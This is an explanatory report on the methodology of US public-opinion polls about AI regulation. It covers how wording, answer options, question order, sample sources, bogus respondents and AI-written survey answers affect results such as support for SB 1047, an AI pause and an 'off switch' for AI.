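| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Leaders' call for a pause | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 72% |
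| YouGov, second poll | Leaders' call for a pause | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll | Leaders' call and critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" leaders' call and other leaders' view | 51% | 25% | 67% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested". The experiment was too small to support much more than that. About 333 people answered each version. With support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is

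1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) = 0.074

or about 7.4 points, before any allowance for weighting. YouGov could not have told a difference of less than roughly 7 points from chance. Even a true difference of 7.4 points would have escaped detection about half the time. The largest observed difference was 4 points, so the true effect of quoting the letter could be anywhere from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 11. For a 4-point difference to stand out from chance, YouGov would have needed about 1,150 people per version.

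The experiment does rule out an effect as large as the one seen with SB 1047. Support for a pause fell by 4 points when YouGov removed the letter and by 1 point when it added the critics. If one-sided wording had created most of that support, it would have fallen much further.

Support changed more between YouGov's two polls than between the wordings. The identical text got 69% on 3 April and 61% a few days later, a fall too large to be chance. YouGov suggested that support was higher in the first poll because it was taken soon after the letter appeared. The preceding questions also differed, and the second poll excluded non-citizens. Wording therefore accounts for less than half of the 12-point gap between the first poll's 69% and the 57% for the bare question.

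Elsey and Moss changed more of the wording. They wrote that "some" leaders had signed the letter instead of giving a number, and said that other technology leaders disagreed. They wanted to reduce demand effects, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants. They also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. They attributed their lower figure to the more neutral framing. The neutral answer probably explains part of the drop, but even among people who took a side, support was 8 points lower than with YouGov's balanced wording. Mentioning that technology leaders were divided may have lowered support more than mentioning unnamed critics did. The samples also came from different online panels, a weakness this comparison shares with the one between the SB 1047 polls.

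### Acquiescence

Some people may agree with whatever statement they are given because they want to save effort, are distracted or don't care about the result, according to *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research. Others may feel that disagreeing with the questioner is impolite. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%.

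TechNet's November 2025 poll included 11 agree/disagree statements on AI, all favouring TechNet's side. Voters read, for instance, that a single national standard would help start-ups compete, and that differing state rules would weaken America against foreign rivals. Agreement ranged only from 60% to 71%, which could mean that voters had a consistent view or that many were agreeing out of habit. A few statements in favour of state laws would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If acquiescence added 10 points to each result, the true figures would run from about 50% to 61%.

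The gap of at least 8 points in the Sentience Institute's 2023 questions on slowing AI is close to Krosnick's figure. An effect that size could easily turn a 45% minority into an apparent majority, but it would not overturn AIPI's result that 86% want an "off switch" for powerful AI. People who click through paid surveys without reading can add to the effect, though they are more a problem with the sample than with the wording.

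Two of TechNet's statements also formed a small experiment, because about half of the voters saw each. One said that individual states should not control the development of AI products for the rest of the country, and 17% disagreed. The other said the same of "large states like California or Texas", and 23% disagreed, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Perhaps some Californians and Texans objected, or perhaps naming states made the statement easier to picture and therefore easier to reject. At least 60% agreed with each statement.

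### Question order

Earlier questions can change later answers by bringing a subject to mind or supplying an argument. In its survey, TechNet asked voters about a national policy before and after the statements against separate state rules and the questions about China overtaking the United States. Because the same people answered both times, the rise from 71% to 75% is unlikely to be chance, but it is small after so much one-sided material. Some voters may have wanted to be consistent with their first answer.

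Concern about extinction also stayed the same when YouGov moved the pause question in April 2023, but YouGov made several other changes at the same time, and the effects could have cancelled each other out.

The order of questions can also affect who is left to answer. Demand Progress began its November 2025 survey with 2,257 likely voters. Only 1,529 answered the 16th question, on whether states should be free to go beyond a national minimum standard, and 1,468 answered the last. The drop suggests that people quit partway through. Those who stayed through a long series of questions on a defence bill were probably more interested in politics than those who left.

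The order of the answers matters too, since some people pick the first acceptable one. According to the survey instructions in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the February question about the pace of AI showed "too quickly" first to some people and "too slowly" first to others. Pew also randomised whether people rated their confidence in the government or in AI companies first. Randomising makes the effects of order roughly cancel out, though order can still influence individual people. "About the right pace" always came after both of the other views, and "not sure" always came last, so rotation did not balance the effects of order on those answers.

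### Answers from people with no opinion

Some people will give an opinion on a policy they have never thought about, and researchers call such an opinion a non-attitude. Elsey and Moss warned of "pseudo-opinions" in AI polling because the topic is complicated and new to most respondents.

AIPI's July 2024 survey gives some idea of how common they are. It asked the same 1,000 Californians about SB 1047 in several ways.

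| Question about SB 1047, July 2024 | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support or oppose it? | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Should your state legislators vote for it? | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Should the governor sign it? | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Is it too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough? | 85% just right or not aggressive enough | 14% too aggressive | Not offered |

At least 12% of the sample supported the bill but did not say that their legislators should vote for it. These people may have liked the idea only vaguely, and not enough to back it when the question was about an actual vote. Without a "not sure" option, nearly all of them had to choose a side, and almost everyone chose to support the bill. Opposition stayed between 14% and 20% throughout. A poll can therefore greatly understate or overstate support by making it easier or harder to answer "not sure".

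Respondents to the national YouGov poll for Economic Security Project Action could also say they were not sure whether they supported SB 1047, and 10% did. They did not have that option when asked whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill, and 80% said he should while 20% said he should not.

Answers can swing widely between wordings even when people hold firm views, so a large swing is not always a sign of non-attitudes. Someone might firmly believe both that the makers of the most powerful AI should test it for catastrophic risks and that the state should not bankrupt small companies. She would support the bill that AIPI described and oppose the one that Bold Decision described, without changing her mind. The gap between those polls shows that voters did not know what SB 1047 contained, but they may still have had values to judge it by.

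### Experiments on framing

Framing means presenting a subject in a way that emphasizes some aspects over others. Experiments since 2020 suggest that a single sentence or a choice of tone has little effect on opinions of AI, while a longer or more pointed message can have a larger effect.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment on 1,936 adults from NORC's probability-based panel. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both statements or neither. Everyone then rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether (scored in reverse). On a combined scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful statement and 2.41 after the frightening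 one, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no statement.

Pictures alone made no clear difference either, but pictures and text together did. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw film villains such as the Terminator with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants Alexa and Siri with the hopeful one. Even this largest gap was only about half a point on the scale.

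*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the common complaint that describing AI in human terms misleads people. Between January and May 2026, American participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers, edited into two versions. In one, language models "behave" in surprising ways and nobody understands "how they think". In the other, the models "exhibit patterns" and nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics such as losing control of AI, the value of safety testing and who is to blame for harm. The human-like language made no substantial difference to their answers.

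A separate group, 97 of the 815 people in the final sample, read articles on catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views did shift substantially, which shows that the experiment could detect a change when there was one. All 815 had passed a reading test, so they had paid closer attention than someone skimming the news. Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure to human-like language might still have an effect over time.

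Framing can also change views on regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Bold Decision's paragraph on jobs and investment was a similar positive account, so it may well have reduced support for SB 1047 before respondents reached the question.

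### What people think "AI" means

Unless the pollster defines "AI", respondents have to decide for themselves what it refers to. Someone thinking of a chatbot that drafts emails and someone thinking of military robots can give opposite answers even if they hold the same views on both.

In October 2025, Second Raven reported in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* that it had asked 500 adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An automated interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT, but others had pictured search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. The more important divide was between people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who had also considered its effects on society.

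| What respondents had considered | More benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

The data do not establish Second Raven's conclusion that what people were thinking about "determined entirely" how they answered. The researchers did not assign anyone to think about society, and people who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses or surveillance to justify their answer. Even among those who considered society, 31% saw more benefits. But the finding fits Pew's and YouGov's results, in which people expect AI to be better for themselves than for society. It also suggests that a question about "products and services" will get more favorable answers than one about "society".

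Defining AI for respondents can narrow what they imagine it to be. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people first defined AI in their own words. Some described a computation and others a sentient, autonomous being. Each then read one of five short definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in data, and 21% said the definition had changed their understanding. The two most effective definitions also made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. However, no comparison group went without a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

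Differing definitions of AI may explain some, but probably not all, of one of the largest gaps between two AI polls. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss thought might bring hostile machines to mind. The experiment by Hou and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that such wording could move opinion by 39 points, although people in 2026 had far more experience of AI than people in early 2023. The answer options also differed. Monmouth's only option between more good and more harm was "equal", and 46% chose it. Rethink Priorities also let people say that AI would do slightly more good or slightly more harm, and only 19% chose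 the middle option.

### When wording matters most

Some critics of AI polling argue that answers depend entirely on how a question is framed. They say most people have no opinion on AI policy until a pollster asks for one, and then base it on whatever they have just read. The SB 1047 polls are their best evidence, because a business group and a campaign for regulation could each cite a poll from the same month that supported its side. The results on state and federal rules also support their argument.

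Still, support for restricting AI has persisted through most changes of wording. More people supported a six-month pause than opposed it in all five versions from April 2023, including those that mentioned critics. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, though AIPI wrote all eight. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that registered voters still preferred safety rules when the question named losing the lead over China as a possible consequence. Among the SB 1047 polls, only Bold Decision's found more opposition than support, and its respondents had read nothing about safety.

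Wording usually moves a result by about 10 points or less if respondents are still judging the same proposal, against the same alternative, with the same answer options. A quotation from an open letter, a sentence about the end of humanity and a long run of one-sided statements all had effects in that range or too small to detect. Results can move by 20 points or more when the pollster changes what the proposal would do, who would pay for it or what the alternative is. Support for SB 1047 was 34 points lower in Bold Decision's poll than in the joint one, and in AIPI's 2026 poll, support for an identically worded ban on local data centres fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards. Removing "not sure" or a middle answer can also change the headline figure a lot, mostly by adding people with weak views to the more popular side.

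Polls show fairly reliably where the majority stands on whether developers of powerful AI should face safety requirements, because the result has reversed only when a pollster's question omitted those requirements. Polls are much less reliable on whether states or Congress should set the requirements. Ordinary-sounding questions on that issue have produced majorities on both sides, so a single percentage means little unless readers also know which alternative respondents rejected.

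## How the choice of respondents changes the answers

In late 2024, two groups of Americans took the same survey about AI. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 66% in one group and 57% in the other, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). The gap is too large to be chance, and the wording was identical, so the difference must come from who answered, although both groups closely matched the census on age and sex.

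### How pollsters build a sample

The address lists used to recruit probability-based panels are slightly incomplete. Pew Research Center's 2023 study *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* describes three panels that recruit from the US Postal Service's file. That file may cover 98% of the population, though some studies put the figure in the low 90s. People it misses cannot be selected. Drawing addresses at random also adds chance error.

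People who refuse to join a panel, drop out or skip a survey can also cause errors. In the three panels that Pew Research Center studied, between 61% and 90% of invited members answered, but the response rates were only 1.4%, 3% and 7% once everyone lost at earlier stages was counted. If the people who take part think differently from those who don't, the result will be wrong even if the draw was random. Finally, pollsters weight the answers to correct for unequal chances of selection and for differences in traits such as age and education.

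Fox News (2025) draws its samples from a voter list, which leaves out people who have not registered. The omission matters only if the pollster wants to describe all adults.

Pollsters build opt-in samples without a list of the population or random selection, and they may not know where the respondents came from. Some buy respondents from a marketplace that pools many panels. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to fellow pollsters, Langer (2026) said that the marketplaces Cint and PureSpectrum list hundreds of panels without explaining how each one recruits.

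Software called a router may assign each person to a survey. In Langer's example, people first answer whether they drink beer, then whether they chew gum, and only then whether they are registered to vote. The router sends beer drinkers and gum chewers to other surveys, so the political poll includes neither group, and the pollster has no way of knowing they are missing.

The company usually fills quotas, accepting people until it has enough women, enough graduates and so on. Everyone starts with the same weight, because nobody knows each person's real chance of being selected. YouGov weights by age, gender, race and education, as well as past vote, party and voter registration. Even so, the result is accurate only if people who signed up think like similar people who did not.

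### Accuracy on facts that researchers can check

Researchers can check AI polls only indirectly, because there is no official count of what Americans think about AI. They can test how well the same kinds of sample measure things the government does count, such as how many people smoke or receive food stamps.

In the 2023 study, Pew Research Center compared three probability-based panels with three opt-in samples, each of about 5,000 adults interviewed in the summer of 2021. It checked them against official figures on 28 topics. For each answer, it measured how far the survey was from the official figure, in either direction, and then averaged these differences.

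| Result | Probability-based panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Best and worst sample | 2.3 and 3.0 points | 5.0 and 6.4 points |
| Topics with an error under 2 points | 52% | 20% |
| Topics with an error over 5 points | 11% | 51% |

The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked in the previous week by 12 points. But all three random samples overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because voters are more willing than nonvoters to join a panel.

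One of the random panels was Pew's own, and Pew weighted all six samples with its usual procedure. It acknowledges that other weights or topics might have changed the comparison. Errors on questions about food stamps also do not translate directly into errors on questions about AI. All six samples came close to the actual result on how people voted in 2020, and a vote is closer to an opinion than receiving food stamps is.

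### Bogus respondents

Some of the errors in the opt-in samples come from bogus respondents, who rush through the survey to collect the reward without trying to answer truthfully. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested ways of finding them in 11,114 opt-in interviews from November 2024.

The survey contained four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist. Nine percent said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of the four questions.

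Mercer compared removing these people with two other methods. One was to use a commercial prescreening service, which tests people before a survey and checks their devices for signs of fraud. The other was to ask for names and addresses and keep only people who appeared in a voter file.

| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews removed | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
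| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic answer in their own words | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average advantage of the answer shown first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Voter-file matching made the sample worse because honest people often refused to give their names, while many bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter. Yes-saying fell from 7% to 1% partly because the trap questions screen out people who say yes. But the other two measures also improved, so the trap questions were evidently removing people who were not reading.

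This kind of yes-saying matters for AI polls because so many of them use agree/disagree items. It adds to the acquiescence of sincere respondents. If a share *b* of the sample agrees with everything, then

reported agreement = true agreement × (1 − *b*) + *b*

| True agreement among sincere respondents | Reported if 7% always agree | Reported if 18% always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 20% |
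| 45% | 49% | 55% |
| 85% | 86% | 88% |

The 18% column shows a pessimistic case, because not everyone caught by the traps would agree with everything. Even in that case, bogus respondents could account for only a few points of the 86% who told the AI Policy Institute that powerful AI needs an "off switch". But they could turn a large minority into a majority or make a rare belief look common.

That seems to have happened in a December 2023 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center put the same question to its random panel, and 3% of that age group agreed (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). Bogus respondents are especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because surveys are often short of both groups. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who claimed to be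 under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 60% of people under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. This result is worth checking in a random sample. Although the question was not an agree/disagree item, it asked about an unusual fear, and bogus respondents often claim to be under 30.

On forced-choice questions, people who click at random pull the result toward an even split. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found 78% to 8% support for safety standards over no regulation, which may therefore slightly underestimate the gap. AIPI bought its June 2026 sample from Cint, whose marketplace was also the original source of Mercer's respondents. AIPI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks instead of removing them, and Mercer notes that many such checks miss most bogus respondents.

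Removing bogus respondents can make a poll less accurate. Before screening, Mercer's sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump won narrowly. After screening, Harris led by 3 points. The sincere respondents leaned too far toward Harris, and the bogus ones had hidden this by claiming to have voted for the winner. AIPI weights by 2024 vote, which should correct such a lean, but it relies on respondents' own reports of how they voted.

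### Answers written by AI

A person can also earn money by having an AI agent fill in surveys. To find out how common this is, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person, then kept the five that best told the two apart. One test checked for unnaturally fast or evenly paced typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

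Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed any of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Verasight, which has polled on feelings about AI, had 9%, and a Cint sample had 12%, although that was only nine people out of 76. Some of those who failed online may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers, since nobody was watching them.

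AI-written answers could distort polls about AI in particular. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing respondents who failed cut the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person result.

Researchers at Prolific reached a more reassuring conclusion in April 2026. They flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 platforms as AI-written, though Mechanical Turk was again an exception, at 16%, according to the newsletter *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026). Prolific sells survey responses and used its own detection tool, so it had an interest in the result. But Zhang's team found that Prolific had the lowest failure rate.

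The cost of running AI agents gives surveys some protection for now. An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that passed the ones it attempted, but it took 22 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That protection would weaken if agents became cheaper. Random panels are safer because nobody can sign up for them. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, who then oversaw the center's survey methods, estimated that someone running fake accounts in opt-in surveys could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel who let AI answer would make about $22.

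### The same AI survey on two online platforms

The 9-point gap on sentient AI comes from the 2024 wave of the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey series. In November and December of that year, 1,099 adults took the survey through the polling company Ipsos and partner panels, and 1,510 took it through Prolific, using the platform's "Representative Sample" option. After weighting, the two groups differed by more than chance would explain on 82% of the items. Prolific respondents saw less risk in AI and had less moral concern for AI systems.

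| Characteristic | Ipsos and partners | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |
| Worked with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |

Pauketat and colleagues tested whether weighting the Prolific sample to resemble the Ipsos sample would remove the gaps between their answers. They split each gap into a part due to the samples' makeup (age, sex, income, politics and familiarity with AI) and a remainder. The average score for perceived threat from AI was 4.72 in the Ipsos sample and 4.47 on Prolific, a gap of 0.25. Makeup accounted for −40% of this gap, or about −0.10, which means that the differences in makeup made the gap smaller.

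The minus sign means that the differences in makeup narrowed the gap between the two samples. With the same makeup, they would have been about 0.35 apart. Prolific users saw less threat than Ipsos respondents who resembled them on every trait in the calculation, so weighting on those traits cannot correct the difference. For moral concern about AI, makeup explained only 4% of the gap.

Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample "nationally representative", but it also came from online panels, including iSay, Dynata and Disqo. The comparison shows that the choice of online source affects the answers, but not which source is right. There is some reason to trust Ipsos more on familiarity with AI, because its 29% is much closer than Prolific's 64% to the 33% of adults who told Pew in 2024 that they had used a chatbot.

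Changing survey platforms can also create a false trend. Earlier AIMS waves, which did not use Prolific, found 58% support for banning sentient AI in 2021 and 62% in 2023. The 2024 Ipsos figure continues that rise, but if the Sentience Institute had switched to Prolific that year, support would have appeared to fall to 57%.

A German comparison suggests that samples differ more in how much people use AI than in what they think of it. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) compared answers given in late 2023 by 1,768 people who had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram with those of 800 people from a random sample. Regular use of ChatGPT was twice as common in the advertisement group. The average relative difference between the samples was 37% for answers about ChatGPT use, but 15% for agreement with four statements about AI.

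### What the margin of error leaves out

The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of a result, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Suppose half the respondents each count as two thirds of a person and the other half as one and a third. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is 1.11, which is roughly the design effect. The design effect grows as the weights become more unequal.

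Readers can work it out from a published margin of error. For the June 2026 poll of 1,007 people by the AI Policy Institute, the simple formula gives 3.09 points, but the reported margin was 4.2. Variance is the square of the quantity that sets the margin, so the design effect is the square of the ratio:

(4.2 / 3.09)² = 1.85

The poll therefore had about as much chance error as a simple random sample of 544 people (1,007 / 1.85). The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes its design effect, so its poll can be used to check this method. For 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, the method gives a margin of error of 3.49 points, and Annenberg reports 3.48.

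| Poll, 2026 | Respondents | Simple margin | Reported margin | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.85 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.48 | 1.67 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A sample can have a small design effect and still be inaccurate. The design effect measures how unequally a pollster weighted the respondents, and doesn't account for people who never had a chance to answer. The Ipsos and Prolific samples had design effects of only 1.07 and 1.19, yet their results differed on most items.

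For an opt-in sample, the margin of error shows roughly how much the result would vary if the pollster recruited again from the same panels in the same way. It shows how far the result might be from the public's real opinion only if weighting removes every relevant difference between people who sign up for surveys and people who don't. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted by Langer, calls a margin of sampling error for such samples "misleading". Its code allows pollsters to report other measures of precision if they explain the assumptions behind them.

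A simple random sample of 5,000 people has a margin of error of 1.4 points, but in Pew's 2023 study, opt-in samples of that size were off by an average of 5.8 points, and even the random panels were off by 2.6. Interviewing more people reduces only chance error, so a very large opt-in poll can have a small margin of error and still be wrong.

### Adults and likely voters

Pollsters have to rely on people's own accounts to identify likely voters. Marquette Law School (2026), for example, asks whether people are "absolutely certain" to vote, are "very likely" to vote, have a 50-50 chance of voting, or don't expect to vote. In Mercer's opt-in sample, 84% of those who called themselves registered voters said they had voted in 2024, while a better estimate puts turnout at about 77%. Either people exaggerate, or voters answer more polls than nonvoters, or both.

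Weighting can also change the share of voters in a sample. In AIPI's June poll, the weighted share of respondents who said they had voted in 2024 was 95%, but only 823 people, 82% of those interviewed, were asked the follow-up question about whom they had voted for. AIPI apparently reduced the weight of the other 184 to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

Polling all adults instead of likely voters probably changes most AI results by a few points. In that poll, the AI Policy Institute found that 89% of Harris voters and 84% of Trump voters wanted an off switch, compared with 76% of people who had not voted or had chosen someone else. If a third of all adults answered like that group, support among adults would be about 83% instead of 86%. The estimate is rough because the group was small. The real difference may be smaller, since polls of all adults already include too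 many voters.

### Are young adults less worried about AI?

In June 2026, 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 34 told the AI Policy Institute that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Later that month, Pew Research Center found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, a slightly higher share than among people in their thirties and forties. Across all ages, the two polls nearly agreed, at 56% and 52% respectively.

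The difference in age bands explains very little. AIPI's youngest group included people aged 30 to 34, and 51% of Pew's 30-to-49 group were more concerned. If those aged 30 to 34 answered like that whole group, Pew's figure for ages 18 to 34 would be about 54%.

In AIPI's poll, 26% of young voters were excited, compared with 11% of young adults in Pew's. The answer options do not easily explain this gap either. Pew offered a mixed answer, while AIPI offered a neutral one and "not sure", but about a third of young people in each poll chose one of these. The questions also differed, so some people may have had different things in mind, but AIPI's mention of "risks" would more likely raise concern than lower it.

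Chance could account for part of the gap. AIPI's age groups contained roughly 200 to 400 people each. With a design effect of 1.85, the 41% has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, and Pew's figure has sampling error too. A true gap half as large would be compatible with both results.

The remaining possible explanations are the panel and the population. Bogus respondents often claim to be young, and AIPI's sample came from a marketplace. If 54% of real respondents in the youngest group were concerned and bogus respondents never chose "concerned", bogus respondents would have to make up 24% of the group to lower the result to 41%. That is a lot, but they could account for some of the gap. Young voters may also differ from young nonvoters, though it is hard to say in which direction.

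Other polls from 2026 suggest that the kind of sample matters.

| Poll | Sample | Answer | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Opt-in, likely voters | More concerned | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65+) |
| YouGov, May | Opt-in, adult citizens | AI is developing too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65+) |
| Pew Research Center, June | Random, adults | More concerned | 55% (18–29) | 59% (65+) |
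| Quinnipiac University, March | Random, adults | Very or somewhat concerned | 78% (born 1997–2008) | 82% (born 1946–1964) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Random, adults | AI will be bad for the country | 47% (18–29) | 30% (65+) |

In the two opt-in polls, young people were 15 to 32 points less worried than older people. In the three random samples, they ranged from 4 points less worried to 17 points more worried. In AP-NORC's random sample, young people were more likely than older people to say AI was moving too fast, while YouGov found the opposite on almost the same question.

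Fox News's May poll, which sampled at random from a voter list, is an exception to this pattern. Voters under 30 were much less likely than the oldest voters to want AI regulation to put the public interest first, so a difference between voters and other adults could still be part of the explanation. Pew's figure is the better estimate for young adults in general, but these polls are not enough to separate the effect of AIPI's panel from the effect of the population it surveys. A pollster could separate them by asking both panels both questions in the same week and reporting young voters and young non-voters separately.

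### The case for opt-in polls

Opt-in polls are much cheaper, because a company that recruits at random has to pay for letters, follow-up and telephone interviews for people who don't want to answer online. Without opt-in panels, there would be far fewer polls on AI, and campaign groups could rarely test several wordings of one proposal.

Opt-in polls can also be accurate. Sides (2024) pointed out in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* that they did better than probability-based polls in the 2020 presidential election. Sides, a political scientist who uses YouGov's samples, argued that accuracy varies by topic and group, so readers should judge particular findings rather than dismiss a whole method. Pew Research Center, which does not use opt-in samples for its own polls, accepts that they may give similar results to probability-based samples when the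 aim is to measure what all adults think.

On the main AI questions, the two kinds of poll do mostly agree.

| Opinion | Random samples | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63% Pew, 64% AP-NORC | 71% YouGov |
| More concerned than excited | 52% Pew Research Center | 56% AI Policy Institute |
| Government should regulate AI more, or does too little | 68% Annenberg Public Policy Center, 74% Quinnipiac University | 66% Navigator Research, 79% YouGov |

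The differences are no larger than those that wording and answer options often produce. This agreement makes it very unlikely that the majorities are an artefact of opt-in panels, though it doesn't prove that the results are accurate, because both kinds of sample consist of people willing to take surveys. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results, but that is weaker evidence because YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the two polls could have shared the same errors.

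Opt-in samples are also useful for wording experiments, since any bias in the sample affects both versions of the question. But the effect of wording may be larger or smaller among the public. Langer quotes a 2026 study by Pape and Price, which found that people in probability-based panels were less likely to be disengaged than those in opt-in samples, and that question wording changed their answers less.

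## Differences between groups and countries, and how much the issue matters to voters

In June 2026, 86% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. A month earlier, when Navigator Research (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts what Congress's top priority should be, 1% chose AI. Both results can be right, because a voter can want an off switch and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

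An opinion has a direction (which side someone takes), a strength (how firmly they take it) and a salience (how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues). Pollsters need a different kind of question to measure each.

| | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Support or oppose, agree or disagree, or a forced choice | AIPI's question on the off switch |
| Strength | A scale with degrees, or a request to do something | AIPI's scale, on which 34% were "mostly" and 22% "somewhat" concerned |
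| Salience | Naming or choosing the most important of many issues | Gallup's "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" |

Pollsters also ask people to rate an issue's importance, but this measures salience poorly because people can rate every issue highly. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. When voters had to name the most important issue facing the country, about 4 in 10 said the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

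People often express more commitment than they act on. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, offered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a choice of three petitions on AI and automation. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample signed when given a link to the real petition at the end of the survey.

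### Democrats and Republicans

The gap between the parties ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the question. The August figures in this table come from a University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) poll of 1,000 adults. Its researchers described the poll in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
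|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it (AIPI, June 2026) | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| The most powerful AI needs an off switch (AIPI, June 2026) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| The US should limit exports of AI to adversaries (AIPI, June 2026) | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| A ban on stronger AI is better than no regulation (AIPI, June 2026) | 73% | 56% | 17 |
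| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Opposed to a data centre in their community (UMass, August 2026) | 76% | 52% | 24 |

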